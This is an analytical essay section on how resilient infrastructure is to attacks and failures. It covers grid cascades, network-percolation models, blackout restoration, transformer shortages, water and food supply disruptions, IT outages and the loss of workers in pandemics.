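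A large collapse is somewhat more plausible than the objections to FERC's study imply, because safety systems can work correctly and still not suit the emergency. In the Iberian blackout, the peninsula's automatic separation from the European grid did suit the emergency and kept the power on elsewhere, according to *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* from the German technology site heise.

### What a cascade leaves intact

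The relays that spread a cascade also limit the damage to equipment. They disconnect it before extreme conditions on the grid can melt power lines or break turbine blades. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force noted that this leaves generators in good condition to help rebuild the system. A cascade therefore cuts power to many more places but adds relatively little to the repairs needed.

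The length of the blackout would depend mostly on the equipment the attacker destroyed directly. But operators would have to restart a grid with important pieces missing, which is harder than what they did in 2003 or 2025.

Cascades also tend to stop at the edges of a grid. The continental United States has three main grids, joined only by limited direct-current links. These links do not require the grids to stay synchronized, so they are much less likely to pass on a disturbance. In 2003 the direct-current links from Québec kept supplying power to New York and New England while the lines around them disconnected. A coast-to-coast blackout would require all three American grids to collapse, and a cascade in one would not normally bring down the others.

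### The argument from networks

Many people who believe that societies are fragile rely on a more general argument from physics. Physicists model a power grid, the internet or any similar system as nodes joined by links, and study how many nodes can be lost before the network breaks into disconnected pieces.

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, most nodes had about the same number of links, while in the other, most nodes had very few and a small number of hubs had many. When 5% of the nodes in the network with hubs failed at random, the paths between the remaining nodes did not get longer, because a random failure usually hits a node with few links. But removing the hubs broke the network into fragments. Albert and colleagues found the same pattern in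 maps of the internet and the World Wide Web.

If essential services resemble the network with hubs, that is another reason not to assume they would survive an attack just because they have long been reliable.

For random failures there is an exact threshold, which Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived for networks whose nodes are linked at random. Imagine following a link to the node at its far end. If that node has only the one link, the path stops there. If it has two, the path continues. A large connected part can survive only if the nodes reached in this way have more than two links on average. Nodes with many links are at the end of many paths, so they count for more in this average, which works out as the mean of the squared number of links divided by the ordinary mean:

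⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩ > 2

In a random network whose nodes have four links on average, the variance of the number of links equals the mean, so the mean square is 4² + 4 = 20 and its ratio to the mean is 20 / 4 = 5. If a share p of the nodes fails at random, the ratio falls to 5(1 − p) + p. The last large connected part disappears when the ratio reaches 2, which happens when about 75% of the nodes have failed (p = 0.75). The review *Network resilience* (2020) gives a shortcut for networks of this type, in which the threshold is 1 − 1/(average number of links), or 1 − 1/4 = 75%.

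However, a "large connected part" can be much smaller than the original network. The same mathematics implies that about 40% of the original nodes are still connected to one another after half have failed, and only about 9% after 70% have failed. A country whose power, water or telephone network had shrunk to 9% of its nodes would be in desperate trouble, even though the network would not have reached the threshold.

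Cohen and colleagues calculated that more than 99% of the internet's nodes could fail at random before the connected part vanished. *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures* examined networks with a similar distribution of links, in which a great many nodes have only one link. When half the nodes had failed, only about a quarter of the rest were still connected to the main part, and that part was gone once more than 90% had failed.

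### Why a power grid is not just a network

The threshold does not describe blackouts, whatever its value for the internet. In 2003 and 2025 the grids collapsed after losing a small part of their equipment, when nearly everything was still connected. The model understates this risk because it leaves out overloads and voltage. It can also overstate the damage, because counting only the largest connected part treats every smaller island as lost, including the one that kept most of New England supplied.

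Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how well network models predict blackouts. In many such models, a failed node's load passes to its nearest neighbours. In a real grid, electricity flows according to physical laws, so a failure may increase the load on lines some distance away and reduce it on a neighbouring node.

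They simulated failures in a standard test grid and in 40 areas of the eastern American grid. Their data for the eastern grid did not include locations. For each simulation, they calculated two measures from the map of connections alone, then estimated the size of the blackout with a model that included power flow. The model disconnected overloaded lines one at a time, recalculated the flows after each loss, and balanced supply and demand in any parts of the grid that became isolated.

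On average, the measures showed similar trends. Deliberate attacks did more damage than random failures on all of them, so the basic point made by Albert and colleagues held even with the physics included. But in individual cases, the loss of connections was a poor predictor of the size of the blackout. The correlation between them was 0.48 overall, so one accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. For random failures it was only 0.21. Many failures that hardly affected the connections still caused very large blackouts.

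Random failures also caused large blackouts far below the 75% threshold. Losing ten random nodes, at most about 3% of any simulated network, blacked out 20% of demand on average. Adding the physics therefore made the simulated grids look more fragile than the network argument suggests, at least when the failures are random.

Hines and colleagues also pointed out that researchers disagreed about whether power grids have the kind of hubs the argument requires. Two earlier studies had used similar data and reached opposite conclusions about which failures would do the most harm, and governments and newspapers had paid attention to both.

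They acknowledged that their own model had limits. Like many others, it used a standard simplification of the power-flow equations that treats voltage as constant. Such a model can simulate overloads of the kind that spread in 2003, but it could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout, which spread mainly through rising voltage. Their model also left out the operators who might intervene in a slower crisis, except for some simple rules for balancing supply and demand. Anyone who quotes a number of targets from a simulation should therefore know which kinds of cascade it can represent.

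### Do linked networks fail more suddenly?

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) argued in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* that modern services are much more fragile because they depend on each other. They modelled two networks, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it, in which each node depends on one partner in the other network and fails if its partner fails. When some nodes fail at random, a few others lose their connection to the main part of their own network. The model counts those as failed too, so their partners fail, which cuts off more nodes in the second network, and the failures continue back and forth between the two.

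For two interdependent random networks with four links per node, their formula puts the threshold for collapse at a random loss of about 39% of the nodes, compared with 75% for one network alone. A single network's connected part shrinks smoothly to nothing as losses approach the threshold, but in the interdependent pair about 31% of the nodes are still working together just before it, and a slight further loss makes them all fail. Networks with hubs normally withstand random failures better than others, but they lose this advantage when they depend on each other, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network.

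If this were true of real infrastructure, the fragility side would have a very strong case, since a country could look healthy until shortly before it collapsed. But the result depends on how the two networks are linked. *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (2011) found that linking two networks does not generally make their collapse more abrupt, and need not when nodes connect mainly to others nearby, as they often do in transport and telephone systems. *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (2015) found that the collapse is gradual when the two networks have most of their connections in common, and gave examples of real systems whose networks overlap in this way.

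The assumption that a node fails as soon as its partner does matters even more. Korkali (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, compared the abstract model with three models that included the physics of a power grid linked to a communication network. Closer links made the grid less vulnerable, presumably because better communication helps operators respond. The exception was the most extreme case, a design in which any communication failure immediately caused a failure in the grid. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, agreed that such studies need the power-flow equations. They also showed that a control system that redistributed power after the first failures could keep the final losses close to the minimum in many simulations.

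The two blackouts fit the critics' view better than the original model. In 2003 the control-room computers of the Ohio utility began to fail at 14:14, and the grid kept running for almost two more hours. The failure left operators less able to see the trouble and act, but it did not itself switch off power lines. In Spain and Portugal, telephone systems at distribution companies and power plants failed after the collapse and slowed the restoration, although the transmission operators' own systems kept working. In both cases, one system's dependence on another mattered mainly because it made it harder for people to respond.

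## How long services stay down, and what preparation changes

A cascade leaves most equipment in working order, so operators mainly have to restart it, which takes hours or days. If an attack destroys equipment, crews must first replace or bypass it.

The fragility argument therefore depends on how long repairs take. To keep a country without power for months, an attacker would have to cause damage that crews could not work around and that still mattered after operators had restarted all the equipment that worked.

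### How operators bring power back

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. In a black start, operators get this electricity from the few generators that can start unaided. A generator runs steadily only if something uses its output, so operators have to connect customers as they go, but they do this in small blocks. A district that has been dark for a day may draw more power than usual at first, because all its refrigerators and heaters come on together.

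Before joining two restored areas, operators match their voltage and frequency and wait until their alternating currents rise and fall in step. If operators connect them too early, the surge can damage equipment or shut both areas down again.

Staff at FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the non-profit that writes and enforces grid standards, reviewed black-start plans at nine utilities. They found that the utilities had enough suitable generators, though some had fewer than they did a decade earlier, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources*. They also recommended testing the plans more and relying less on a single fuel. Nine utilities is a small sample, and even with a good restart plan, burnt-out transformers would still have to be replaced.

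If important equipment is missing, operators restart what is left and ration the power. Crews reroute cables, bring in generators and build temporary lines, often with help from other utilities. Most customers can have electricity again long before crews finish the permanent repairs.

### Berlin in January 2026

Early on 3 January 2026, an arson attack damaged several high-voltage cables in Berlin. About 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses in the south-west of the city lost power in freezing weather. *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026), an analysis from the Polish research institute OSW, reports that about 100,000 people and 74 care homes were in the affected area.

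According to the grid operator's log, Stromnetz Berlin's *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026), crews reconnected about 7,000 households within a day. By the early morning of 7 January they had reconnected about 21,000, mostly by rerouting local cables. Later that day, roughly 100 hours after the attack, a temporary high-voltage line restored power to the rest. The company expects to finish repairing the original network by the end of 2026.

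The repair will therefore take nearly 90 times as long as the blackout did. A forecast based on the repair time would have predicted a year-long blackout. FERC's Len Tao may also have based his 18-month forecast on repair time.

*Resilienz in Berlin* (Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues, June 2026), the report of a commission appointed by the mayor, judged the repair quick for the amount of damage but was more critical of the emergency supplies. Generators and fuel ran short, while some of the federal relief agency's generators stood unused. One clinic burned 1,800 litres of diesel in about 20 hours. At that rate, it would need 21,600 litres for ten days.

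The commission also found that gas and district heating still reached nearly every building, but residents could not use them without a spark to light the boiler or 20 to 30 watts to run the pump that circulates hot water. About 95% of the city's solar installations could not supply this power because they could not run separately from the grid. A 25-watt pump uses 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day, which a portable battery can supply, so a little inexpensive preparation would have made the blackout much less harmful.

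Broemme and colleagues reported no injuries or deaths, though early counts can miss indirect deaths. DW's *Berlin blackouts cast light on infrastructure in Germany* (2026) describes thousands of increasingly frustrated people, many of them elderly or disabled.

The blackout affected only 3% of Berliners, and the commission warned against applying its lessons to a blackout of the whole city. Ten mobile power units came from another German state, and Stromnetz Berlin thanked many other network operators for their support in *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026). In a city-wide blackout, more than thirty times as many people would have needed the same generators.

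### Which blackouts last

Some of the best-documented blackouts compare as follows.

| Blackout | People affected | Damage to equipment | Time until the last customers had power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | More than 50 million | Almost none | About 17 hours |
| North-eastern US and Canada, 2003 | About 50 million | Little | Four days in parts of the US; rolling cuts in Ontario for over a week |
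| South-west Berlin, 2026 | About 100,000 | Several high-voltage cables | About 100 hours |
| Auckland, 1998 | A city centre | A few main cables | More than five weeks |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | More than 3 million | Much of the island's grid | About eleven months |

Of the five cases, Auckland best supports the view that societies are fragile, since a few failures kept the centre of a modern city short of power for more than a month. But the area affected was small. Puerto Rico's blackout lasted longest because the hurricane had brought down lines all over the island, not just at a few sites. None of the five combines little damage, a large area and a long outage, though five cases can't show that the combination is impossible.

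Large transformers are the most plausible way to get all three at once, because a few of them carry most of the power and they take a long time to replace.

### The wait for a transformer

*Assessment of Large Power Transformer Risk Mitigation Strategies* (2016), a study by the consultancy ICF for the US Energy Department, concluded that replacing several large transformers at once would be difficult, partly because manufacturers build each one to a utility's specifications. Even at Metcalf, where nobody lost power, repairs took nearly a month.

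The wait has grown since then. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that it rose from about six months to more than two years within four years. The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that waits had doubled or tripled since 2019, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*.

Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, estimated how much equipment the United States would need for growth and for replacing old units, converted that into tonnes of copper, steel and other materials, and compared it with the likely supply. If electricity demand grows quickly, they expect the country to be about 28.5% short of transformers and related equipment by 2030. Tuddenham puts the shortfall for transformers alone at almost 15% over the next four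 years, or about 25% if trade is badly disrupted. With modest growth there would be enough transformers.

Yao and Dvorkin used materials as a stand-in for factory capacity because manufacturers keep much of the relevant information private. Their forecast is therefore a weak guide to how many transformers the factories could finish in a crisis. Power Magazine reports that some people in the market deny there is a real shortage.

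An urgent replacement could take less than the two-year wait for an ordinary order, because much of the recent increase is probably time spent in a queue. If a government moved emergency orders to the front, the delay might fall back towards the 5 to 16 months that most buyers of high-voltage transformers faced in 2010. American law already lets the government give some orders priority. Officials could also take units that manufacturers had nearly finished for other customers, such as data centres, if the specifications were close enough. In this respect, a country in a building boom might be better placed than one whose factories had closed for lack of orders.

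But priority only helps while urgent orders are few compared with what the factories produce. After very heavy losses, urgent orders would have to wait behind each other. Imports may also be uncertain in wartime. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report from the council that advises the US government on infrastructure, ranked domestic production as the safest source, followed by Canada and Mexico, and then overseas allies.

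### Shared spares

A utility that can get a spare transformer doesn't have to wait for a factory to build one. ICF described three American sharing programmes. In one, members commit to sharing transformers after a terrorist attack, but only if the President has declared an emergency. The other two help utilities find each other's spares, but they are voluntary and hold no stock. ICF concluded that further research was needed to determine how much the programmes reduced the risk.

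Sharing spare transformers protects utilities well against an attack on one area, but much less well against the national attack that the most alarming estimates describe. Suppose ten utilities each own one spare. If an attack destroys five transformers at one utility, that utility could replace only one on its own, but all five with the others' help. If an attack instead destroys two transformers at every utility, there are ten spares for twenty losses, and sharing makes no difference because each utility needs its own spare.

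A spare transformer also has to fit the site that needs it. The Department of Homeland Security and the Electric Power Research Institute paid for a prototype that could quickly replace the most common types of very large transformer, and ICF reported that it worked. Yao and Dvorkin also favour more standard designs. If one spare fits twenty sites instead of two, a country needs far fewer spares to prepare for an attack whose location it can't predict.

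Congress asked the Energy Department in 2015 to plan a national reserve of transformers. In 2017 the department recommended relying on the industry's own programmes instead.

### Guarding the most important substations

The main American response to Metcalf was a mandatory security standard, which FERC ordered in March 2014 and approved that November. It applies to owners of the highest-voltage substations and some smaller ones. Owners must identify which of their sites could cause instability or cascading failures if lost, assess the threats to those sites and write a security plan. Outside reviewers check each stage, but owners choose the protective measures.

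By February 2018 NERC had audited about 45% of the companies that had identified critical substations, and it had found no major failures. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security*, which reports the audits, concluded that the grid was probably more secure than five years earlier but not necessarily secure enough, given the industry's own view of the risks. Many of the planned improvements were still waiting for money or approval. NERC keeps its detailed findings confidential, so outsiders can't judge how good the plans are.

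Critics object that the standard covers few sites. In 2016 a rifle attack on a small substation in Utah, below the standard's voltage limits, reportedly cut off 13,000 customers for up to eight hours. In December 2022 an attack in North Carolina left about 45,000 customers without power, some of them for four days. FERC then told NERC to review whether the standard should cover more substations. In April 2023 NERC advised against this, saying that wider criteria would not identify more sites critical to the whole grid. It did propose clearer rules for the owners' assessments.

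Both sides have a point, but about different harms. People in a rural county care about a four-day blackout whether or not it spreads. But an attack on a small substation is unlikely to cause a national blackout, so NERC's narrow focus is sensible when the question is how few strikes could disable a country. A more important weakness for that question is that owners may miss combinations of substation losses that are dangerous only together if they assess each loss separately.

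### Planning for services to fail

American policy has since moved towards accepting that some attacks will succeed. Nick Andersen, the acting head of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told a conference in June 2026, "We are going to see an adversarial disruption of our critical infrastructure." The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive described the new approach as a shift from earlier policies that concentrated on keeping intruders out. It also reported that in May CISA had advised operators to prepare to run essential services cut off from outside networks "for weeks to months" and to practise working by hand.

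Berlin's commission similarly asked that, by 2029, everyone responsible for essential services be able to keep their core functions going for ten days without outside supplies.

Ten days would have covered the January blackout twice over, but not the months assumed in the fragility argument. CISA's target is longer, but its advice is mainly about cyberattacks, and a plant run by hand still needs power. The advice is also voluntary, and Andersen was sceptical about making such measures compulsory for water utilities, many of which are short of money.

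Stronger connections between regions would help with the shortage of power itself. Congress asked NERC to study how much more electricity American regions should be able to send each other. After a year, NERC concluded that 35 gigawatts of extra capacity would be "prudent" insurance against extreme heat and cold. In February 2026 FERC said it would take no action, according to *FERC brushes off transmission study mandated by Congress* (Behr and Camacho, 2026). It noted complaints from parts of the industry that the study had used outdated demand figures and had not compared the costs of new lines with their benefits.

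The missing comparison is a good reason not to order 35 gigawatts of new lines based on this study alone. The complaint about demand is a weaker reason to do nothing, because demand has been growing faster than planners expected and newer figures might well show a greater need. NERC had weather in mind, but the same lines would let undamaged regions supply a damaged one. Like shared spares, they would help less if every region were short at once.

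### Which measures would change the number most

A simple model can show how much depends on the ability to live with reduced supply. Suppose that each destroyed facility removes the same fraction f of the supply that operators could otherwise restore. The first losses then do the most damage, as McNamara's analysts expected for Soviet industry. After N losses, the share of normal supply left is

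S = (1 − f)^N.

If each loss removed 5% of the remaining supply, five losses would stop a society that couldn't function below 80% of its normal supply. Stopping one that could keep going on 25%, or about six hours of power a day for everyone, would take 28. Ukrainians have lived through days with as little as six hours of power. The second number is about six times the first for any small percentage removed per loss.

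In the same model, each spare that crews can install offsets one loss, so ten usable spares would raise the threshold from 28 losses to 38. They would not change how many losses could cause a blackout on the first day.

This crude model describes the supply after a restart, but a cascade may cut off all power for the first few hours. It also assumes that operators can send the remaining power wherever people need it. They could not do that in Berlin, where the rest of the city had electricity but the cables supplying the south-west were damaged. Rationing works only if power can reach each district by more than one route. Some American utilities have considered building new connections partly to make particular substations less important, according to NERC officials cited by the Congressional Research Service. Berlin is adding connections in the affected area until 2030.

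Preparing to run a damaged grid at a fraction of its normal output would probably do the most to raise the number of targets an attacker would have to hit. This preparation includes tested restart plans, alternative routes, rationing that reaches every district, and enough fuel and small generators for places that can't go without power between turns. Interchangeable spares come next, because they limit how long the rationing has to last. Guards and walls mostly make each strike more likely to fail. If half of all attempts failed, an attacker who needed 28 successes would have to make about 56 attempts, so physical security adds more when the other measures have already made the required number large.

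## Water, food, communications and the people who run them

Six hours of electricity a day will keep people alive only if they can also get water and food, and if enough staff come to work to run the systems that still function. The fragility argument assumes that water, food and staff all run short soon after a failure. Accidents, storms and a pandemic have tested that assumption, but mostly in one city or one industry at a time.

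### A city without running water

Water is the most urgent need, because most people would die within days without it. It is also heavy, so relief crews can bring in far less than pipes normally carry.

Jackson, the capital of Mississippi, had to rely on relief crews in 2022. That August, record rain and flooding left the city unable to maintain water pressure, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General (2025). Three such failures in less than two years, all during extreme weather, left tens of thousands of customers without water. After the August failure, roughly 160,000 people in and around the city depended on bottled water for weeks, the Mississippi Free Press reports.

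The state's emergency agency promised to open seven distribution sites within 48 hours of the emergency declaration, according to SuperTalk Mississippi (2022). Each family could take two cases of bottled water and fill its own containers with water for other uses. By the time the sites closed on 16 September, the city, the state and the National Guard had given out more than 11 million bottles, according to FEMA, the federal disaster agency. FEMA also reported that 2,900 households that could not reach the sites received separate help. Water pressure had not fully recovered when the handouts ended, according to Stribling in *Federal watchdog says state health department contributed to Jackson water crisis*.

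Eleven million bottles is about 69 for each of the 160,000 people, or roughly four a day. If these were ordinary half-litre bottles, each person received about two litres a day, which is enough to drink but less than 1% of the 300 litres or so that an American normally uses at home. During an earlier failure in 2021, thousands of people went weeks with low pressure or none and collected water in buckets to flush toilets and bathe, according to ABC News' *Water crisis in Mississippi capital developed during failures in oversight, watchdog says*.

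Jackson is evidence that people can survive on a very small part of a normal service, but it also shows how much they depend on outside help. The relief effort worked because almost everyone else in the country still had running water. Americans buy about half a litre of bottled water per person per day, so giving the whole country the two litres each that people in Jackson received would have required a huge increase in bottling.

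It would be hard to cause a national failure of water supply by damaging water systems alone. The United States has around 50,000 community water systems, and most are not connected to one another, so a loss of pressure in one city does not spread to others the way an overload spreads through a power grid. But the systems need electricity, so estimates of deaths from lack of water depend heavily on how long a blackout lasts.

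Jackson's water system was in poor condition before the flood. Between 2017 and 2021 its pipes broke 7,321 times, or 55 times a year for every 100 miles of pipe. The industry's benchmark is no more than 15. The city had also struggled for years to staff its water plants. Yet state inspectors gave the system an average score of nearly 4 out of 5 from 2006 to 2021. From 2015 to 2020 they found at most one significant deficiency in each inspection, except in February 2020, when they inspected the system alongside federal inspectors and found 18.

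A better-maintained system might have survived the same flood. Estimating how much damage a country's services can withstand therefore requires knowing their actual condition, which the official scores in Jackson reflected poorly.

### Do cities hold only three days of food?

Writers on collapse often say that a city has only three days' food. An early version of the idea is the remark, usually credited to the American journalist Alfred Henry Lewis in 1906, that only nine meals (three days' food) separate mankind from anarchy. The remark was about human nature, but people now repeat it as a fact about supply chains.

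Recent British evidence supports part of the claim. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found in *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) that shops keep little or no stock on site. Storage is expensive, so they rely on continual deliveries. In a 2025 government survey, 66% of people said they had enough no-cook food at home to last their household about three days. The rest had less or did not know.

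But shops and kitchen cupboards hold only part of a country's food. Manufacturers and cold stores also hold some, and grain stores hold far more after a harvest. Finland's government owns enough grain for about nine months. Private American grain stocks, as noted earlier, would last much longer. Few households could make much use of raw grain, though. Sweden has started to build a grain reserve and is considering mobile mills to process it.

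Three days' stock of food lasts longer if some deliveries continue. By the earlier formula, T = S / (c − p), it lasts 15 days if deliveries fall to 80% of normal and people keep eating as usual, and 30 days if people also cut their consumption to 90% of normal.

By the same formula, shelves can empty even when nothing is wrong with the supply. If everyone buys twice as much as usual while deliveries continue as normal, three days of stock runs out in three days. *Farmer and farm worker illnesses and deaths from COVID-19* describes how American shops ran out of some goods in March 2020 after a sudden rise in demand. In a rush like this, the city as a whole has as much food as before, but the missing food is mostly in the homes of people who stocked up. Those who arrived late or couldn't afford to stock up can still go short.

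Healthy adults can live for weeks without food if they have water. The ten Irish republican prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 drank water and survived for 46 to 73 days. Infants and people who are already ill have much less time. Three days is a reasonable guess at how soon shops would be bare if all deliveries stopped, but it is a poor guide to when large numbers of people would begin to die.

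### How food supply has held up

Britain's food supply has come through several recent shocks, including the COVID-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine and cyberattacks on retailers. The National Audit Office found that businesses kept enough food available overall, usually with little government help. They switched suppliers, used other routes and sometimes limited how much each customer could buy.

Food prices rose by 19.2% in the year to March 2023, which hurt poor households most. During the pandemic the government spent £200 million on 4.7 million food boxes, about £43 each, for people whose health made it dangerous to go to the shops.

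The American food system also mostly held up through the trade wars, floods and pandemic of 2018 to 2022, according to ASU News' *America stress-tested its food system, and it mostly held* (2026). A team that included the researcher Karakoc used federal freight data to track the movement of food between regions over that period.

None of these shocks stopped deliveries across a whole country. The National Audit Office says that neither the British government nor British businesses have faced a catastrophic failure of food supply. In 2023 officials rehearsed a national power cut and found that many departments' plans would not have kept essential services going. The department responsible for food then considered a full emergency plan, but decided in 2024 that it would cost too much for such an unlikely event and is working on a more basic one. Its officials are less confident that businesses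 will be able to handle the shocks of the next five to ten years on their own.

The same department had long maintained that no single facility in the food system was important enough to go on the government's list of critical assets. If one closed, competitors would be able to fill the gap and would have a commercial reason to do so. The department is now reconsidering this view, and some people in the industry disagree with it. If the view is broadly right, it would be much harder to cut off a country's food with a few strikes than the three-day figure implies. But competitors can fill a gap only while they have power, fuel and working computers themselves.

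### What British experts fear

Some specialists are more worried than this record suggests. Jones, Bridle and colleagues (2023), in *Scoping Potential Routes to UK Civil Unrest via the Food System*, asked 58 food experts how likely Britain was to have an outbreak of unrest that injured one person in 2,000, or more than 30,000 people. 40% of the experts put the chance at 20% or higher over the next ten years, and 80% put it that high over the next fifty.

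The 40% is a share of the experts, not the chance of food riots. The other 60% thought the chance over ten years was lower than 20%. Jones and colleagues also worked backwards from the unrest to the food problems that might cause it. This is a good way to find overlooked risks, but describing an event in detail can make it seem more likely than it is.

Most of the experts thought that a problem with distributing food was the more likely cause of unrest in the next ten years. Over fifty years, more than half chose a shortage of food in the country as a whole. Jones and colleagues report that the experts also emphasised that the causes are connected and could trigger each other.

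The survey gives some support to the three-day claim, which also describes a failure of distribution. But even the unrest the survey asked about would injure only one person in every 2,000. It would be a national disaster, though the government would probably still be there to deal with it.

The food policy specialist Tim Lang spent two years investigating how ready the British public is for a food crisis. *Just in Case* (Lang, Neumann and So, 2025) presents the results in a report for the National Preparedness Commission, an independent group of experts on crisis planning. It calls for a move from "just-in-time" supply, which keeps stocks low to save money, to "just-in-case" supply, according to the farmers' union NFU's page *UK food security in ‘precarious state’, warns National Preparedness Commission*.

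Lang doesn't think households can solve the problem by themselves. Farmers Weekly's *Urgent call made to improve UK food systems resilience* reports his view that people need infrastructure, guidance and support as well as stored food. The report recommends that the government give better advice on what to store, how much, and how to prepare it in an emergency. It also strongly emphasises the role of communities, which can help people who have no money or space to store food themselves.

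In *Food in shocking times*, Lang writes that nobody can say whether the public is prepared without knowing which shock is coming. The same caution applies to the three-day claim, since a cupboard of tins that is ample for a week of snow would not last through a year without deliveries. *Just in Case* makes a strong argument that Britain has thin reserves, which would shorten the time available for repairs, but thin reserves do not show how likely deliveries are to stop.

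### Two failures of computer networks

On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed computers running Microsoft Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many of the machines could not stay running long enough to receive a fix, so staff had to repair them one at a time. The company said that about 97% were working again six days later. Delta Air Lines recovered more slowly than its rivals and cancelled around 7,000 flights in five days.

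The other large failure began late on 19 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies. The company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the automatic programs that update a kind of address book, which computers use to find one another. One program had fallen behind and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another program then deleted the old set because it was out of date. This left no address for a database in one American region, and many of Amazon's other services there depended on that database.

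The engineers restored the missing addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but recovery took almost twelve hours more. While the database was unreachable, servers had lost their connection to the system that managed them. When the database came back, so many servers tried to reconnect that their requests expired before the system could process them and had to be sent again. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted the management system in stages, much as grid operators reconnect customers in small blocks after a blackout.

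Users lost access to services including ChatGPT, Disney+, Snapchat and the payment service Venmo, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). The messaging service Signal was also down for hours, as heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports. But servers that were already running when the trouble began kept running, whereas in the models of linked networks a node fails as soon as its partner does. Amazon's customers with copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies.

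Both failures support one part of the argument that societies are fragile. A single mistake can disable millions of machines if they all run the same software, or thousands of services if they all use the same supplier. Neither failure required anyone to damage a building, and nor did the Iberian blackout.

They are much weaker evidence that a society would stay disabled. The equipment was intact, so most services came back within hours or days, as after the blackouts of 2003 and 2025. The telephone networks, electricity and water supplies kept working. People could still ring each other, pay in cash and write things down. A failure that also cut off the telephones for weeks would be a much harder test, and no large modern country has been through one.

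The CrowdStrike failure took longer to fix because people had to repair so many machines manually. An organisation with plenty of technical staff could recover in a day, while one with few might need a week.

### How researchers estimate the loss of workers

Every repair and workaround described so far depends on essential workers. Most research on how many of these workers a society can lose concerns pandemics, which could keep many of them at home at once.

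*How resilient is the United States' food system to pandemics?* (Huff, Beyeler and colleagues, 2015) simulates the whole American food system with fewer workers. Its model tracks stocks of food and the flows between them over time, and is the same general kind of model that the MIT team used to study nuclear attacks. In the model, a severe pandemic could cause significant and widespread food shortages if it cut the available labour by more than 25%. Huff and colleagues expected severe consequences for society, but thought the details were too hard to predict.

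Huff and colleagues also discuss an earlier government study, which estimated that losing 25% of labour would cut food production by 49%. With a 10% loss, every part of the food system would keep operating, but with major shortages. They considered 10% far too optimistic for a severe pandemic, because official planning documents expected 20 to 40% of workers to be absent.

The 49% figure is almost twice the loss of labour. If every stage of the food supply slowed by a quarter, total output would also fall by about a quarter, since each stage would have a quarter less to handle. For output to fall by half, some stages must lose a larger share of their output than of their workers, which can happen if a site can't operate below a certain number of staff. Whether this happens depends on how easily people can change shifts, move between sites or simplify the work. A model with fixed staffing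 rules will therefore predict larger shortages than one that lets managers adapt.

The other method is to count the minimum number of workers a society needs. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) did this for the first three months of a pandemic much worse than COVID-19, in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*. Several of them work with ALLFED, the non-profit that also studied farming without industry. They started from an estimate of 55 million essential workers in the United States, by the government's 2020 definition, and asked how many were "vital", meaning that they could not work from home and that basic needs would go unmet without them.

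They estimated 25 to 82% of the 55 million, or about 14 to 45 million people. The high figure comes from an earlier study of the jobs in each sector. The low one is based on much poorer service, in which shops and restaurants close, food goes directly to people's homes, and hospitals postpone everything that can wait.

The estimate varies by a factor of three, mainly because of disagreement about what counts as keeping a society going. Three-quarters of essential workers could in principle stay at home on the low figure, but fewer than a fifth could on the high one. Both figures assume that the people who turn up can do the most important jobs.

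### What COVID-19 showed about absence

The pandemic of 2020 was a mild test of these estimates. Mulhall and colleagues cite figures showing that American agriculture lacked about 1.9% of its labour that year, while its production fell by 2.6%. Production fell by more than labour, as the government study had predicted, though the ratio was smaller than predicted. But production also fell for other reasons, such as restaurants closing and some farmers having no buyers. No national shortage of food workers came close to 25%, so Huff's main result remains untested.

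American beef and pork output fell much further for a time, to 40% below the previous year's level in late April and May 2020. *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry* (2025) puts the largest fall in livestock processing at up to 45%. Many plants had closed or slowed down because COVID-19 was spreading among their workers. Over the whole of 2020, however, the value of the country's meat, eggs and milk was only 9% below the forecast. The industry made up much of the lost output within months, and shoppers could buy other food.

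About a third of water utilities in the United States also had staff shortages that affected their work, according to Mulhall and colleagues, but there was no widespread loss of running water. Institute for Progress' *How to maintain food supplies in future pandemics* points out that many parts of the energy industry had already planned for this kind of disruption.

The number of people who fall ill is a poor predictor of how many will be absent. Many American food workers said early in the pandemic that they would go to work while ill, often because they felt they had no choice, according to *Exploring U.S. Food System Workers’ Intentions to Work While Ill*. Working while ill may have kept production up in the short run, but it also exposed their colleagues to infection.

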